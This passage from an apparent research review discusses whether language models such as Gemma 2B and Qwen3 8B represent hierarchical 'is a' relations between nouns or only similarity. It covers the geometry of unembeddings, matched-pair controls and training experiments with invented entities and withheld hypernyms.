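Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had explained the geometry of Gemma 2B's unembeddings differently. They began with what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the model's final vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between, say, "sparrow" and "dog". Those odds depend on dot products with the unembeddings, so the animal vector must have the same dot product with "sparrow" as with "dog". It is then perpendicular to the difference between birds and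 mammals. By similar reasoning, a parent's vector p should be perpendicular to whatever the child's vector c adds to it:

$$p\cdot(c-p)=0$$

Park and colleagues whitened the unembeddings, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction across the vocabulary. They then estimated vectors for 593 WordNet noun categories. The cosine between p and c − p was close to 0, as predicted.

They also checked the effect on the model's predictions. Moving from "plant" towards "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06. This calculation uses only the model's last step and gives the same answer for any text, so it can't show whether earlier layers work this way.

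*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that almost all vectors in such a space are nearly perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, and whitening pushes word vectors closer to right angles. The post showed similar plots for nonsense categories, for untrained vectors, and for joy and sadness, which should not be perpendicular because they are opposites.

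Park replied that the plot for joy and sadness didn't use an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between sadness and the difference between joy and sadness was 0.68. Park also agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines and pointed to new ones. When the researchers gave each category a random parent, the cosine was far from 0.

The condition p·(c − p) = 0 is the same as c·p = |p|², so the component of the child's vector along the parent's must equal the parent's vector. If c and p are unrelated and equally long, c·p is about 0 and the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71, which explains this baseline. The result for real parents therefore can't come from the tendency of random vectors to be perpendicular.

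However, shared data can produce cosines near 0, and it did so even after the researchers shuffled the unembeddings, because every word used to estimate the vector for "bird" is also used to estimate the one for "animal". When they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, the shuffled vectors gave cosines of about −0.2, while the cosines for the real vectors stayed near 0.

Nava and Wyart repeated this last test on vectors built from f(d) alone, without any language model. The cosines were again close to 0 for real parents, though more scattered than in Gemma, but not for random parents. So the near-right angles don't require a hierarchy-specific mechanism in the model.

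But WordNet distance is an input to f, so these artificial vectors had the hierarchy built in. The experiment shows that pairwise co-occurrence is enough to carry a hierarchy from text into vectors. That doesn't make the hierarchy less real, and Park and colleagues may still be right about how the vectors behave once they exist. Neither team reports trying a false parent that resembles the child, such as "fish" for "whale", so it is unclear how well the test separates category membership from similarity.

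### What matching on one number leaves

The fitted curve also shows what the two kinds of counterfactual would look like in an idealised text. In the small tree, the true pair (bird, animal) has (bird, fish) as its similarity-matched partner and (bird, plant) as its abstraction-matched one:

| Pair | Steps apart | M on the fitted curve | Occur together, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird, animal | 1 | .57 | 1.80 times |
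| bird, fish | 2 | .17 | 1.18 times |
| bird, plant | 3 | .05 | 1.05 times |

Neither counterfactual pair has the same score as the true pair. A model that used only this score could separate (bird, animal) from both false pairs with a cutoff such as .3.

Roller and colleagues found that a noun's closest sister term was more similar to it than its closest hypernym was, which seems to contradict the table. But they compared the closest word of each kind, while the curve shows averages over many pairs. They also used different vectors, including some built from narrow windows. Whether a sister term is too similar or not similar enough for a fair match may therefore depend on the measure.

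The match is exact if the true pair skips a level. (Bird, organism) and (bird, fish) are both two steps apart, so both have an M of 0.17, and their cosines are the same. Even so, a program that had only the co-occurrence table could tell that "organism" is more general than "fish". "Organism" occurs with plant words as well as animal words, and its M values with the other six words add up to 1.81, compared with 0.98 for "fish".

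An obvious response is to match on generality too. In this idealised world, that is impossible. The distance between two nouns is

$$d(x,y)=\text{depth}(x)+\text{depth}(y)-2\,\text{depth}(z)$$

where z is the lowest category that includes both. If y is a hypernym of x, then z is y itself, and the distance is depth(x) − depth(y). For any other y at the same depth, z is higher up and the distance is greater. So once the levels of both nouns and their similarity are fixed, the truth of "x is a y" is fixed as well. No false pair could match a true one on all three.

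Real text does contain pairs like (whale, fish) and (bee, bird), because usage only roughly follows the taxonomy.

Even a perfect match on similarity and generality would leave other clues to hierarchy in the text. "Feather" probably occurs more with "eagle" and "bird" than with "bee", however similar bees and birds are overall. Phrases like "birds such as eagles" are another clue, as is the tendency of a general noun to occur wherever its hyponyms do. A model trained only on text has to learn the relation from such clues, so noun pairs that excluded all word statistics would leave no relation to detect. A matched pair can still exclude a particular, simpler explanation.

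### Can a match remove too much?

The opposite worry is that a similarity control removes part of the relation itself, which statisticians call overmatching. Birds have feathers and lay eggs, so people write similar things about different birds. If category membership causes some of the similarity, holding similarity constant also removes some of the effect of membership.

Suppose, following the geometry of Park and colleagues, that the vector for "bird" consists of an animal part and a part specific to birds, and the vector for "mammal" consists of the same animal part and a part specific to mammals. If all three parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the cosine between "bird" and "mammal" is 0.5, and all of it comes from the category they share. A researcher who treated this similarity as a nuisance would discard the model's record that both are animals.

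The argument for matching is that "is a" means more than similarity. A raven is at least as similar to a crow as it is to many of its hypernyms, but it isn't a crow. Comparing related nouns with dissimilar ones therefore can't show that a model represents the relation rather than just giving related nouns similar vectors. The early classifiers that accepted (rifle, animal) show that a high score can easily come from something other than the relation.

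The case against matching is strongest when the result is negative. If the difference between true and false pairs disappears, the model may lack the relation, or matching may have removed the evidence of it. Closely matched pairs are also unusual because they depend on atypical members, such as penguins for birds, and on close non-members that people may reasonably count as members, such as spatulas for tools. A model could fail on these pairs and still handle typical birds such as robins and ravens correctly.

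Whether noun pairs should be matched for similarity depends on the claim. Matching is necessary to show that a model distinguishes category membership from similarity. It isn't necessary to show only that a model's vectors contain information about categories, and requiring it could mean missing some of that information. It is safer to report both the raw and matched differences, because the relation's own contribution probably lies between them. Using the raw difference attributes all of the similarity to the relation, while using the matched difference attributes none of it.

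### Controlling the statistics during training

Real nouns come with whatever statistics the training text gave them. Two studies from 2026 changed the training instead.

In the experiment with invented entities, Sobotka and colleagues controlled which words occurred together. Their sentences attached properties to entities, as in "bisder gruffles deakly", and never named a category. Entities in the same lowest category shared six properties, those related only at the next level up shared four, and the rest shared two. Within each level, every entity-property pair occurred equally often.

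The sentences for each level formed one block of text that contained all eight entities in random order. Two members of a category should therefore have appeared near each other no more often than any other two entities, unlike related nouns in Wikipedia. The models still learned the categories and treated members of the same category as similar, so shared properties were enough without extra co-occurrence between the names. This also supports the overmatching worry, because the similarity resulted from categories the researchers had already set.

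Sobotka and colleagues then trained models on a second taxonomy that put the same names into different groups. The models' inferences changed to follow the new groups, so the names themselves could not explain the result. The effect was weaker than in models that had learned only the second taxonomy. In the main experiment, the effect faded within a few hundred training steps after the researchers stopped adding the sentences.

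Shared properties are also word statistics, so the study identifies a statistic that is sufficient, but it doesn't show knowledge beyond statistics. The study also contains no category nouns, so it has no "is a" pairs.

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, withheld hypernyms when training models to answer questions about pictures. In these models, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a projector converts the vectors into input for a language model. The researchers trained only the projector. Their main image encoder had been trained without text.

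In the strictest version, the training questions were only about specific things, such as "Is there a crow in this image?" The researchers then showed the models new pictures and asked about 53 hypernyms, such as "bird", that had not appeared in any training question. The models scored well above chance. When the researchers replaced the smaller language models with untrained ones, performance fell close to chance, so the link from "crow" to "bird" must have come from the language model's earlier training on text.

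Xu and colleagues also trained projectors on wrong labels. In one version, they shuffled labels within a category, so that "crow" went with pictures of penguins. In the other, they shuffled labels across categories, so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B and average the F1 for "yes" and "no" answers:

| Labels during training | Score on withheld hypernyms |
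|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within categories | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |
| No model, always the more common answer | 39.2 |

The language model was the same each time, including any information it contained about crows and birds. If it simply applied the rule that crows are birds, kayaks labelled "crow" should have counted as birds too, but mostly they didn't. The outcome depended on whether the pictures that went with a category resembled each other.

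The pictures didn't have to show the right category. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped labels between pairs of categories, so that bird names, for example, went with pictures of school supplies. The score was 51.5 with swapped labels and 57.5 with correct ones, where chance was 34.7. The difference between swapped and correct labels was not statistically significant.

One possible reason for the failure with kayaks is that the projector can't learn to turn such different pictures into vectors that the language model treats as bird names. It might instead learn another way to answer the training questions. The result would then reflect a limit of the projector, not of the language model's knowledge.

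Withholding the hypernyms rules out a learned association between pictures of crows and the word "bird", but it doesn't change the text statistics of "crow" and "bird". The false questions also used hypernyms drawn at random, so a picture of a crow might come with a question about tools or desserts. A model could reject most of these questions using similarity alone, because crows are nothing like tools. Questions about similar false categories, such as whether a picture of a whale contains a fish, would better test whether the model relied on category membership or similarity.
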